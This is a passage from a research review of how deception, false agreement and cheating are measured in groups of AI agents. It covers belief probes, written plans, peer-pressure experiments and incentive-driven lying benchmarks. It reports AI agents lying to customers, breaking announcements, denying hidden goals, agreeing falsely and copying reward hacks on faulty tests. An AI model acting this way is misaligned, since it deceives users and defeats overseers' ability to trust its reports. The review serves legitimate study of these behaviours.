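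The mostly correct first answers on Bluesky and in Congress suggest that agents do use their private signals at the start of an episode. It is less clear whether the same agents still use that information later, when they contradict it. One way to find out is to look at moments when an agent's neighbours are evenly divided, because conformity then favours neither answer. An agent that uses the information should then answer as the head predicts. A stronger test would be to alter the agent's internal state at such a moment until the head's output flips, and check whether the answer flips too. The same test under a unanimous majority would reveal little, because the pressure to conform could outweigh any belief.

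Experimenters could also make the belief easier to establish by giving a few agents the right answer in context, during both training and testing. Populations trained at α = 1 would show whether the network can use this evidence. If the informed agents in a conforming population then repeated a false majority answer, the case for calling them liars would not depend on the belief head.

### How misreadings inflate the count

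Even a fairly accurate reader flags many honest answers as lies when lies are rare. Suppose agents give 1,000 answers, 50 of which are lies, and the reader gets one answer in ten wrong. It flags 45 of the 50 lies and 95 of the 950 honest answers. The measured lying rate is 14%, while the true rate is 5%, and about two-thirds of the flagged answers are honest.

In general, if the true rate is r and the reader errs with probability e on lies and honest answers alike, the measured rate is

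m = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e.

| True lying rate | Reader's error rate | Measured lying rate | Share of flagged answers that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 2% | 6.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 68% |
| 15% | 10% | 22% | 39% |

An experimenter who knows e can recover the true rate from r = (m − e)/(1 − 2e). This corrects the overall rate but does not identify which flagged agents lied.

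Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, provided that the reader is equally accurate in both. With an error rate of 10%, true rates of 5% and 15% would be measured as 14% and 22%, so the gap shrinks but does not disappear. If the error rate differs between conditions, the comparison can mislead. For example, if the reader erred 2% of the time in one condition and 10% in the other, a true rate of 5% in both would be measured as 6.8% and 14%.

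This matters for the consensus game because the belief head's training error is larger at low α, where Seier and colleagues also found more lying. Few agents were classed as liars above α = 0.5, which shows that the head rarely misclassifies honest agents there. But truth-seeking agents speak mainly when they are fairly sure, while conforming agents also speak when their beliefs are close to 50%, where a small misreading can make an honest answer look like a lie. Some of the increase in measured lying could therefore be error. Training two heads separately at each α would help estimate how much. If each head made independent errors 10% of the time, the two would disagree on about 18% of answers. This comparison would miss any errors that both heads shared.

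A second count, limited to confident agents, would also help. If an agent's belief head gives 1 a probability of 0.55 and the agent answers 0, it has probably guessed to fit in, and it is hard to say that it suppressed a conviction. The second count would include only agents whose belief heads gave one answer a probability above two-thirds, the point at which a truth-seeking agent would speak, and would report the share that gave the other answer. Repeating it with a threshold of 0.9 would show how often agents contradicted firm beliefs.

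### Plans written before speaking

Language models can write down what they intend before they speak, so an observer can compare the written intention with the message. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately wrote its intended action and what it would announce, then made a public cheap-talk announcement, then chose its action.

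In a game where diners split a bill, an agent tells a planned lie if it plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and then orders the expensive one. If it plans and announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one after hearing the others, it has changed its mind, and its announcement was sincere when it made it. If it plans to order the expensive dish but announces the cheap one, its announcement is a lie even if it then orders the cheap one.

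The table covers groups in which all five agents ran on the same model. Each cell gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke, followed by the percentage that they broke after planning a different action from the one they announced.

| Game | Main tension | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Splitting the bill rewards expensive orders | 96.7 / 96.6 | 26.7 / 26.2 | 98.4 / 98.2 |
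| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3 / 15.9 | 36.6 / 27.0 | 98.6 / 98.6 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Overfishing leaves everyone with nothing | 74.2 / 40.2 | 53.8 / 48.0 | 10.1 / 2.8 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Someone must volunteer or all lose | 29.2 / 1.3 | 61.9 / 27.5 | 65.7 / 57.2 |
| Public Goods | Everyone shares what each contributes | 25.5 / 23.5 | 19.8 / 18.2 | 87.6 / 82.9 |
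| Weakest Link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3 / 11.6 | 0 / 0 | 25.0 / 18.8 |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in Weakest Link and broke most of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Honesty also changed with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round and 6% in the second. It kept ordering the expensive dish but now usually announced it truthfully, so its payoffs barely changed.

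Written plans can reverse a judgement based on actions alone. In the El Farol game, 49% of Claude's announcements contradicted its plan when it made them, compared with 21% of GPT-5.2's. Actions alone make GPT-5.2 look less honest, because it broke 49% of its announcements and Claude broke 37%. GPT-5.2 often changed its plan after receiving the other agents' announcements, while Claude often announced an action it did not plan to take and then took it.

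Llama's behaviour in the Diner's Dilemma is harder to classify. In almost every round, it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, as it had planned. These announcements were lies by the definition used here, but members of the group earned 2.99 each per round, compared with 2.00 in the GPT-5.2 group, where everyone ordered the expensive dish. An agent that announces a selfish choice and makes a generous one does not obviously gain from being believed. Listeners could have learned to reverse these announcements, as with a reversed code, but the agents rated one another's trustworthiness at only 1.07 out of 5.

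Shi and colleagues also mixed models in the Diner's Dilemma. A single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments and lost money by cooperating. Two of their results cast doubt on this. Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish when other Llamas announced the expensive one, so they cooperated even without a promise of cooperation. And Llama lost more among the Claude agents, whose deception rate was 14%, than among the GPT-5.2 agents, whose rate was 79%. Testing whether false announcements caused the losses would require repeating the games with the announcements removed or shuffled.

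The plans also may not reveal what the models intended. Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation, because a written plan is only another output and may not reflect the process that produced the action. Their prompts make plans and actions more likely to match, since the agent sees its plan again before it announces and before it acts. The first prompt also has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest to the agent that the two can differ.

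Both concerns are testable. Just before the agent makes its final choice, researchers could replace its written plan with one that names a different action. If the agent followed the substitute, the written plan was influencing its action, but if it acted as before, the plan may have been only commentary. Researchers could also run the same games without a planning stage to see whether asking for a private plan makes agents break more of their announcements.

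*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes these experiments, shows that deception varied with the set-up. In one-shot games that required an announcement, the model's written reasoning usually gave no sign that it was aware of deceiving when it did so. In a resource-gathering simulation with no announcement stage, the planned deception was silence, which a count of false messages misses. Experimenters who rely on written plans should therefore check what the agent intends to leave out as well as what it intends to say.

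### Probes trained on instructed lies

A probe for lying classifies a message as a lie or not from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A belief head predicts the fact an agent's message describes, so an observer still has to compare that prediction with the message. Researchers can train the probe without knowing the truth about every subject that might come up later.

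In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested probes in a text version of the game with five crewmates and two impostors. They first compared 18 models over 2,054 games and found that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason were better at deceiving as impostors than at detecting impostors. They tested the probes on Phi-4, a small model whose activations anyone can inspect. They trained the probes on other material, in which prompts told a model to be honest or dishonest, and then applied them to the game.

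They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depended on how much of the text they included.

| Text included | All actions | Speech only |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself | 0.653 | 0.984 |
| Plus the agent's private reasoning | 0.948 | 1.000 |
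| Plus the agent's observations | 0.938 | 0.967 |
| Plus the instructions that assign its role | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores in the last row are the least impressive, because the model is told in its instructions that it is an impostor. Even without those instructions, the probe may be detecting the role more than the deception. Another language model labelled the actions and could see each player's role, and its deception labels nearly coincided with the impostor role. Crewmates almost never lied. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso scored lying separately, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.941, as expected if impostors sometimes tell the truth and the probe is partly tracking their role. A better test would check whether the probe can separate an impostor's lies from the same impostor's truthful statements.

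The probes failed on a set of common misconceptions that came with no instruction to be dishonest, so they were not simply detecting false sentences. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think the probes failed because Phi-4 was not trying to deceive anyone, and they found that it often returned to the truth. When they gave it the opening of a false claim about what happens if you cross your eyes for too long, it wrote that they would get tired and sore. The probes did make some crude mistakes, such as reacting to harmless uses of the word "suspicion".

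Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that researchers can label. A feature for promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, and one for acts of deception scored 0.851. They tried to make impostors played by another model, Llama 3.3 70B, more honest by changing the strength of the best features. Small changes had no visible effect, and large ones made the model write nonsense.

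A feature can therefore track deception without controlling it. The failure is another reason not to assume that a network uses the information a researcher can read from it. It does not prove that these features play no part in deception, because the intervention may have been too crude.

Probes trained on instructed lies are of limited use here unless they also recognise lies that nobody requested. The best recent evidence on this comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts. About half of the transcripts contained a falsehood, and nearly all the falsehoods were contextual. They then tested the probes on introspective lies, using two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a goal that only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell which model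 was lying. The best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

An earlier 2026 study by Cooney and co-authors found probes ineffective in this setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues may have succeeded because they used a larger dataset and more flexible probes. Their probes also detected lies that widely used open models told under pressure about politically sensitive subjects. Together, these results are good evidence that a probe trained on visible falsehoods can recognise lies that depend on what a particular model believes.

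The probes also did well on coding agents. In one set of tests, they had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted a question after each step, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores with "No" and "Yes" filled in as the agent's reply. But the deception was designed, because they had instructed the agents to pursue a hidden task.

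None of these tests involved a model that learned to lie because a group rewarded it for agreeing. The obvious next experiment is to reward language models for agreeing with a group, then apply a probe trained only on lies that models were instructed to tell. Asking the models the same questions without the group pressure would independently check what they believed.

When lies are rare, a large share of the statements a probe flags can be honest, even if its AUROC is high. If 5% of denials were lies, and a probe caught 94% of them but also flagged 3% of honest denials, about 38% of the denials it flagged would be honest.

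### Asking agents what they believe

The simplest way to learn what a language model believes is to ask it, but the answer may be another lie, particularly if the agent has a role to hide. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) discusses a Werewolf experiment in which werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, judged by their own reports of whether they were being honest. It calls self-reporting a weaker standard than comparing statements with facts logged by the game. However, such a log cannot by itself separate lies from honest mistakes.

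Asking an agent whom it suspects can also change the game, because the agent may then act more consistently with its answer. MafiaScope, a tool for the similar game Mafia, avoids this by asking its questions in a copy of the agent's context, so the answers never enter the game.

Listeners usually have less reason to hide their beliefs, so asking them can show whether a lie worked. In the Carnegie Mellon thesis *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) asked 21 models about their beliefs in 8,718 games of Among Us. Before and after each discussion, players estimated the probability that each of the others was an impostor. For the 11 models that allowed it, Mirakhor also asked a yes-or-no question and read the probabilities the network gave to the two answers. The stated probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that they roughly matched how often the suspects were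 impostors.

Mirakhor scored deception by how far crewmates' suspicion of an impostor fell during a discussion, so a fall from 40% to 30% scored 0.10. When each model played against copies of itself, impostors' average scores were negative for all 21 models, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167. Llama 3.2 3B won 60% of its games as impostor, more than any other model, but its discussions left crewmates slightly more suspicious of the impostors.

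The impostors won mainly by killing crewmates and surviving. With four crewmates and one impostor, the crewmates won 94% of games, but adding a second impostor reduced this to 46%. In games between different models, a model's rating as impostor correlated only weakly with its deception score (0.22), while its rating as crewmate correlated strongly with its skill at identifying impostors (0.81). A high win rate is therefore poor evidence that a model deceives well, and Mirakhor concludes that a model can win often without deceiving.

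A score below zero probably doesn't show that deception is absent. As in Rescue the General, a deceiver cannot, on average, mislead listeners who have learned how it behaves, so even a skilled one may score below zero. Crewmates also hear from one another during a discussion, so their suspicion of an impostor could rise despite a successful lie. To isolate the effect of the impostor's words, one could replay the same discussion with the impostor silent. If suspicion rose further, the impostor's statements had been protecting it.

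The results also provide little evidence about whether models would choose to lie, because the simulator gave each impostor an alibi after a kill and a menu of three possible lies, and a filter rejected confessions and some impossible claims. With the filter on, 55% of impostors' statements in meetings contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 18% without it. Despite this help, impostors were on average under more suspicion after the discussions than before.

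## Separating false agreement from a changed mind in language-model groups

An agent that switches to the majority's answer may have been persuaded and now treat that answer as true. It may instead be going along, stating the majority's answer while its own belief stays the same. Or it may be copying the most common answer it sees without drawing on any view of its own. Only an agent that goes along is lying to fit in, which some agents in the consensus game also did.

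Psychologists had already faced this problem in studies of people. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked volunteers to compare the lengths of lines, an easy task, in groups where everyone else gave the same wrong answer. Many volunteers followed the group. An observer could not tell from their answers whether they doubted their own eyes or only wanted to avoid standing out. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these two processes. Under informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence, and their private beliefs may change. Under normative influence, they want acceptance or fear rejection, so they conform more when others can see what they say.

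Experimenters can apply this distinction to language models by changing either what the peers know or whether they can see the answer, without assuming that a model wants acceptance. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) did both in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They prompted each model to prefer displaying either an apple or a banana in a room, told it that its peers preferred the other fruit, and asked it to vote. With four peers, four of the six models followed them more often in a named ballot than in a secret one. GPT-5.1 barely responded to the named ballot, but it conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Five of the six also conformed more when told that the peers had inspected the room. Both kinds of influence therefore seem to affect language models. However, an agent that prefers apples and votes for bananas has not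 necessarily lied, because a vote is a choice rather than a claim.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tests models on cases where an agent's private evidence and the group's cancel out. Models more often followed their private evidence in a medical task and the group's in a more uncertain legal one. The legal result suggests normative influence, but a model might also overvalue the group's evidence for reasons unrelated to social pressure.

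### When experimenters record only the changed answer

Most conformity experiments compare a model's answer before and after it sees what its peers say. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone and, in a separate run, after six scripted agents have all given the same answer. The conformity rate is the share of questions that the model gets right alone but wrong in the group.

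Weng and colleagues tested 11 models. For the largest model in each of five families, the conformity rate averaged 23.5% when the six agents gave a wrong answer. It rose to 31.3% when those agents had answered earlier questions correctly. The highest average, 47.2%, came when the agents had been wrong on earlier questions and then gave the right answer. This last figure is better evidence of distrust than of conformity, as Weng and colleagues call it, because a model that gets such a question wrong has rejected the majority's answer.

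BenchForm does not collect a private answer from a model after the group has influenced it. Weng and colleagues did ask two models, in 514 cases they classed as conforming, why they had chosen their answer and what they would choose if asked again. Llama 3 70B said it would change its answer in 59% of its cases and Qwen2 72B in 12%. These replies don't show what either model believed when it first answered, because asking a model to justify an answer may itself lead the model to abandon it.

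*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared harmful and helpful influence on 2,500 questions. Four small open models answered, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. In mixed groups, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Model | Right answers abandoned: mixed peers | Right answers abandoned: all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected: all peers right |
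|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

The share of right answers abandoned was 47 percentage points higher with unanimously wrong peers than in mixed groups, while the share of wrong answers corrected was only 19 points higher with unanimously right peers. Part of this gap comes from the choice of baseline, because the right answer already had the most support in the mixed groups. Qu and colleagues also point out that questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. They did not collect a private answer after peer influence, so Qwen's near-total agreement with unanimous peers could be persuasion, going along with the group, or copying.

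Agents sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to their peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 1,040 questions on which they disagreed. When the agents reconsidered without seeing one another's answers, they changed 37% of their answers. When they had kept an answer and were then shown what the others had chosen, they switched to a peer's answer 29% of the time.

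Hao and colleagues also found that peers corrected more than they misled. When at least one peer was right, 33% of wrong answers became right, while about 24% of right answers became wrong. These figures cover only the stable answers and are adjusted for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. Qu and colleagues may have found the opposite because their groups were scripted and unanimous, or because their models were smaller. Hao and colleagues did not ask for a private answer after exposure to peers either.

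In some experiments, agents have no belief of their own to go against when they agree. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a *Science Advances* study in which De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each of 50 agents one of two opinions, represented by random letters. An agent saw a list of everyone's current opinions and chose again, updating ten times on average. Groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, while groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, the majority's influence weakened in larger groups, but the strongest models could still coordinate in groups of more than 1,000.

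These agents had no memory, no evidence and no instruction to agree, and neither letter was correct. Their agreement resembles an arbitrary convention, so asking for their answers privately afterwards could not have exposed a lie. A follow-up study used Asch-style visual tasks, which the models always got right when answering alone. They often gave wrong answers after seeing a group do so, especially a group of "scientists" or "judges" rather than "kids" or "chatbots". It is unclear whether the models were persuaded, because an expert's answer is better evidence but may also be harder to contradict in public.

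Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, tested whether the spiral of silence described earlier also occurs among language models. They had 100 agents rate a film in turn on a scale of 1 to 10. Some agents saw the average of the earlier ratings, some had a persona describing their job and interests, and some had both or neither. When agents had both, an early majority tended to grow until most ratings agreed. With only the average, ratings stayed close to where they had started, and with only personas they remained varied.

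Every agent had to give a rating, so none could stay silent. Zhong and colleagues did not ask for a private rating afterwards, so it is unclear whether the minority changed its mind or only the rating it reported. The ratings from the persona-only condition could serve as the first private ratings, but finding out which happened would also require a second private rating.

### Asking in private before and after

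An experimenter can distinguish false agreement from persuasion by following each agent through four steps:

1. Ask the agent for its answer in private.
2. Show it its peers' answers.
3. Ask for an answer that the peers will see.
4. Ask again in private, using a copy of the agent's context so that the reply never enters the discussion.

The public answer and the second private answer should come from separate calls with the same history. Otherwise the agent may repeat its first reply just to stay consistent.

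Suppose 100 agents privately choose A, the right answer, and then see a group unanimously choose B. Suppose also that every later answer is either A or B.

| | Second private answer: A | Second private answer: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Public answer: A** | 40 keep their answer | 5 change their minds without saying so |
| **Public answer: B** | 25 agree falsely | 30 change their minds and say so |

The persuasion rate is (30 + 5)/100, or 35%, and the false-agreement rate is 25/100, or 25%. An experimenter who saw only the public answers would count 55 conforming agents and would not know that 25 of them still chose A in private. They would also miss the five agents that publicly defended A after privately switching to B.

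These rates need a control group, because answers can change by chance. Suppose another 100 agents that start with A answer the same questions without seeing any peers. If 6 of them choose B in the second private answer, and 4 others choose B only in public, the peers account for about 29 points of the persuasion rate and 21 points of the false-agreement rate. The control also helps identify answers that no influence explains. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024), an early study that collected private answers before and after a debate, found that some agents ended with opinions that neither they nor anyone else in the debate had expressed.

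Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, applied this procedure in every round of a discussion. Among agents whose previous private answer differed from the visible majority's, c is the share that then stated the majority's answer. They call c the withholding rate, although these agents speak rather than stay silent. Among the agents that stated the majority's answer, the internalization rate, a, is the share whose new private answer also matches it. The false-agreement rate is therefore c(1 − a). In the example above, c is 0.55 and a is 30/55, which again gives 25%.

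Mansuri and colleagues used these rates to work out when a small, correct minority can win over a group. In their model, an agent that states its own answer and sees others disagree reconsiders with probability ρ and then reaches the right answer with probability r. The net correction rate is γ = ρ(2r − 1), and the minority grows if

(1 − c)γ > ca.

The left side represents correct beliefs gained through open disagreement, and the right side those lost when agents adopt the majority's answer both publicly and privately. The minority therefore grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.8, then γ is 0.3 and the threshold in the example is about 0.35. Since c is 0.55, the minority would shrink. If a were only 0.1, the threshold would rise to 0.75 and the minority would grow, even though more agents would agree falsely. In this model, false agreement does less lasting damage than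 persuasion because an agent that has kept its belief can still voice it later.

In a follow-up experiment with four language models, Mansuri and colleagues made agents always state their private answers. This increased the benefit of discussion only for GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed. The other three already gave much the same answers in public and in private, so false agreement was not a general feature of these models.

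### When private answers change and when they don't

On factual questions, a model's private answer can change more than its public one. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a chatroom to discuss one factual question for 16 rounds. Up to three of them had instructions to argue for the same false answer, and the ordinary agents had no warning. Huang and colleagues asked each ordinary agent for its private answer at the start and after every round. The study covered six language models.

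Without planted agents, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One planted agent raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three present, ordinary agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of turns after they had seen the claim, but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. In a discussion about the birthplace of the painter Jan van de Cappelle, who was born in Amsterdam, an agent called Grace privately gave the planted answer, "Orchies", but in the chat only asked about the discrepancy.

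False agreement was rare. Agents that still gave the right answer in private endorsed the false answer in 2.3% of their turns. They rejected it in 61.9% and mostly hedged or avoided the subject in the rest. An observer looking for lies told to fit in would have found few and missed a great deal of persuasion and some withholding.

An agent's private answer can still be a report of what the group thinks. The original question asked agents to draw on both their knowledge and the discussion, so Huang and colleagues returned to the saved conversations and asked for the agents' own views. The share giving the false answer at the end fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. It is therefore unlikely that most agents were just summarising the discussion, but they could still have been copying from it.

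A better test for copying than deleting the chat would be to ask an agent a question that depends on the answer but that nobody has discussed. An agent that accepts Orchies as the painter's birthplace should say he was born in France, but one that only repeats the name might still say the Netherlands. Deleting the chat would not reveal copying because these models' weights are fixed, so even a persuaded agent would return to its original answer.

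The pattern reverses when agents have a social reason to avoid disagreeing. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had pairs of agents discuss decisions such as whether to submit a manuscript. At each turn, the agents gave a public answer and an off-the-record one that their partner would never see. The prompts didn't tell either agent to agree, but in some conditions they gave one agent a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a future grant.

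That agent's public and off-the-record positions differed about 3% of the time without the added pressure and about 40% with it. When the pressure came from a past relationship, the rate was 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. In some off-the-record answers, the agent gave career risk or an obligation to a sponsor as its reason for agreeing in public. This is closer to lying to fit in than anything Huang and colleagues found, though it involves one influential partner rather than a majority. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the off-the-record answers as true beliefs, because the promise of confidentiality is also part of the prompt and may lead the agent to feign candour.

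The two experiments fit Deutsch and Gerard's distinction. Repeated claims about a fact changed private answers, while a relationship that discouraged dissent created a gap between private and public answers. The experiments also differ in their models, tasks and group sizes, so a direct test would vary how strongly dissent is discouraged while keeping the question and the peers the same.

Prompts can also create the gap by design. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied groups of 20 agents, 16 of which had instructions to oppose a policy in private. Between 64% and 94% of these opponents, depending on the model, conformed in public. Their prompts also said that they wanted to fit in and that most others supported the policy. With both statements removed, 52% to 92% still conformed, so the statements do not explain most of the conformity. But YS asked for private views only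 before the discussion, so some of the conforming agents may have been persuaded. YS also counted neutral remarks as conformity, so others may have said nothing false.

### Cheating spreads without a hidden belief

Peers can change what agents do as well as what they say. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a much smaller effect.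 In unmonitored teams, the cheating rate was 70% with a cheating peer and 64% with a silent one. Vaid's results are strong evidence that exposure to peers can change conduct, but they are not evidence of what the agents believe. An agent may take an accepted cheat as permission or learn from it how to pass the test, and it can copy the cheat without stating anything it believes to be false.

### Prompted groups and trained groups

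The language models in all these experiments were prompted, not trained together. Their weights did not change during the discussions and they earned no reward for agreeing, so their conformity must come from the prompts and from earlier training, which included human text and, for many models, feedback that favoured answers people liked. The agents in the consensus game, by contrast, learned to conform from reward alone. The experiments with language models show that false agreement can occur without a conformity reward, but they are only indirect evidence of what reinforcement learning in groups would produce.

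A conformity reward depends only on the public answer, so an agent gets the same reward whether it has been persuaded, is going along or is copying. If experimenters trained language models with such a reward, they could not tell from a rise in public agreement which of these the training had encouraged. They would need to measure the rates of persuasion and false agreement before and after training, using new questions and unfamiliar peers. An agent that had learned to go along should show more false agreement in these new groups, but its private answers should change no more often than before.

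## Finding where the dishonesty came from

An experimenter who finds more lying after a change still has to work out what caused the increase. The basic method is to hold the game fixed, vary one possible cause, and see whether the amount of lying changes. In most experiments, the possible causes are an order to lie, permission to lie, an incentive to lie, the rules for communicating, and the agents' training.

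Changing two of these at once can mislead. Suppose an experimenter runs four versions of a sales game and gets these invented lying rates:

| | No permission to lie | Permission to lie |
|---|---|---|
| **No commission** | 2% | 5% |
| **Commission on each sale** | 10% | 40% |

The commission alone adds 8 percentage points to the rate of lying, and permission alone adds 3. The other 27 points of the rise from 2% to 40% appear only when the agents have both, so the lying in that version has no single source. Someone who compared only the 2% and the 40% might attribute all 38 points to the commission.

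### Incentives and direct orders

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which separates lies that models tell because they have an incentive from lies they are instructed to tell. Language models play customer-service agents whose employers would rather not give customers what they are owed. Each case includes a written policy, a customer's record and a request, such as one for a refund to the customer's card.

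Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the policy entitles the customer to, with no customer present and nothing at stake. The benchmark scores the conversation for lies only if the model answers correctly, which largely rules out ignorance as an explanation for a later denial. The model then talks to a simulated customer for up to ten turns and chooses an outcome, such as a card refund or store credit. In 64 of the 112 cases, the customer is entitled to what they request. The other 48, where refusal is correct, test whether the model and the judge can recognise a justified refusal.

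The experimenters kept the cases fixed and changed a private note in the agent's prompt. In the control version of the note, they told the agent to follow the policy accurately. In the incentive version for refunds, they warned it that a card refund would count against its performance and told it to avoid one. In the ordered version, they told it to deny that a card refund was available and make up a plausible reason, and they included sample dialogues.

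The table shows the share of scored conversations in which six of the 18 models lied, averaged over three levels of customer trust.

| Model | Control | Incentive | Order to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 1.0% | 44.3% | 96.9% |
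| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 53.1% | 86.4% |

Across all 18 models, the average lying rate was about 24% with the incentive and 69% with the order. MiniMax, Gemini and DeepSeek looked about equally dishonest under the order, but with only the incentive, DeepSeek lied about fifteen times as often as MiniMax. Lying under an incentive is better evidence of what a model does when nobody has asked it to lie, because lying under orders mainly shows that it can lie and will obey.

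However, the refund note in the incentive version also orders the agent to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation", which could be read as permission to lie. The agent could have followed this order honestly, for example by persuading the customer to prefer store credit, so the lie came from the agent. But because the note combines an incentive with an order, comparing it with the control does not isolate the effect of the incentive. A fourth version of the note could mention that refunds count against the agent's record and leave out the order to avoid them.

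The neutral question also covers only the customer's entitlement, whereas the lying rate includes other false claims, such as invented fees or deadlines. For the 15 models with saved transcripts, a third of the lies under the incentive came from conversations in which the agent disclosed the option the customer was entitled to. Excluding such conversations lowers the lying rate from 21.9% to 14.7% under the incentive and from 63.3% to 52.1% in the ordered version, so the gap between the versions remains. The control helps show whether the other false claims were ordinary mistakes, because mistakes would appear there too. None of the 16 models with reported control results made false claims in more than 2.1% of control conversations.

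Changing the customer's initial trust had little effect on how often agents lied, but it strongly affected how often their lies succeeded. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, about 18% of lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. The agents never saw the trust level directly, so they may not have known when a lie was likely to work.

When a prompt assigns an agent a malicious role, as in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), any resulting deception is designed, as with the hidden roles described earlier. Experiments with such prompts can show how well a group copes with a saboteur, but not whether agents would start lying without the role.

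### Permission to lie

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested the effect of permission to lie in a game of war and conservation. Twenty agents, all running on GPT-5 mini, build industry and weapons, which use up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. An agent can attack one neighbour per turn and steal its industry if the attacker has more weapons. An agent can also tell its neighbours whom it will attack next turn, or that it will attack nobody. In some runs, the prompt adds that agents are allowed to lie.

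Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents then did. Agents broke 44% of their declarations when they had no permission to lie and 65% when they had it.

| Broken declaration | Declared | Did | Without permission | With permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Attack agent A | Attacked nobody | About 26% | About 30% |
| Diversion | Attack agent A | Attacked agent B | 17% | 34% |
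| Backstab | No attack | Attacked | At most about 2% | At most about 2% |

The bluffing figures are what remains after subtracting the other two types from the totals. Most of the increase came from diversion, which doubled.

Bhandary and colleagues conclude that agents prefer evasion to breaking a promise of peace. The low rate of backstabbing does not show this, because it is a share of all declarations, including threats, rather than a share of peaceful promises. If only 4% of declarations promised peace, a backstabbing rate of 2% would mean that agents broke half of those promises.

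A broken declaration is a lie only if it was false when the agent made it. A neighbour may respond to a sincere threat by building more weapons, leading the agent to call off the attack or pick a weaker target. So some of the 44% are probably changes of plan.

The difference between the conditions is better evidence. If agents changed their minds equally often with and without permission, those cases would cancel out, and the extra 21 points would be lies that permission encouraged. They may not cancel exactly, because agents with permission also attacked somewhat more often, which could have disrupted more plans.

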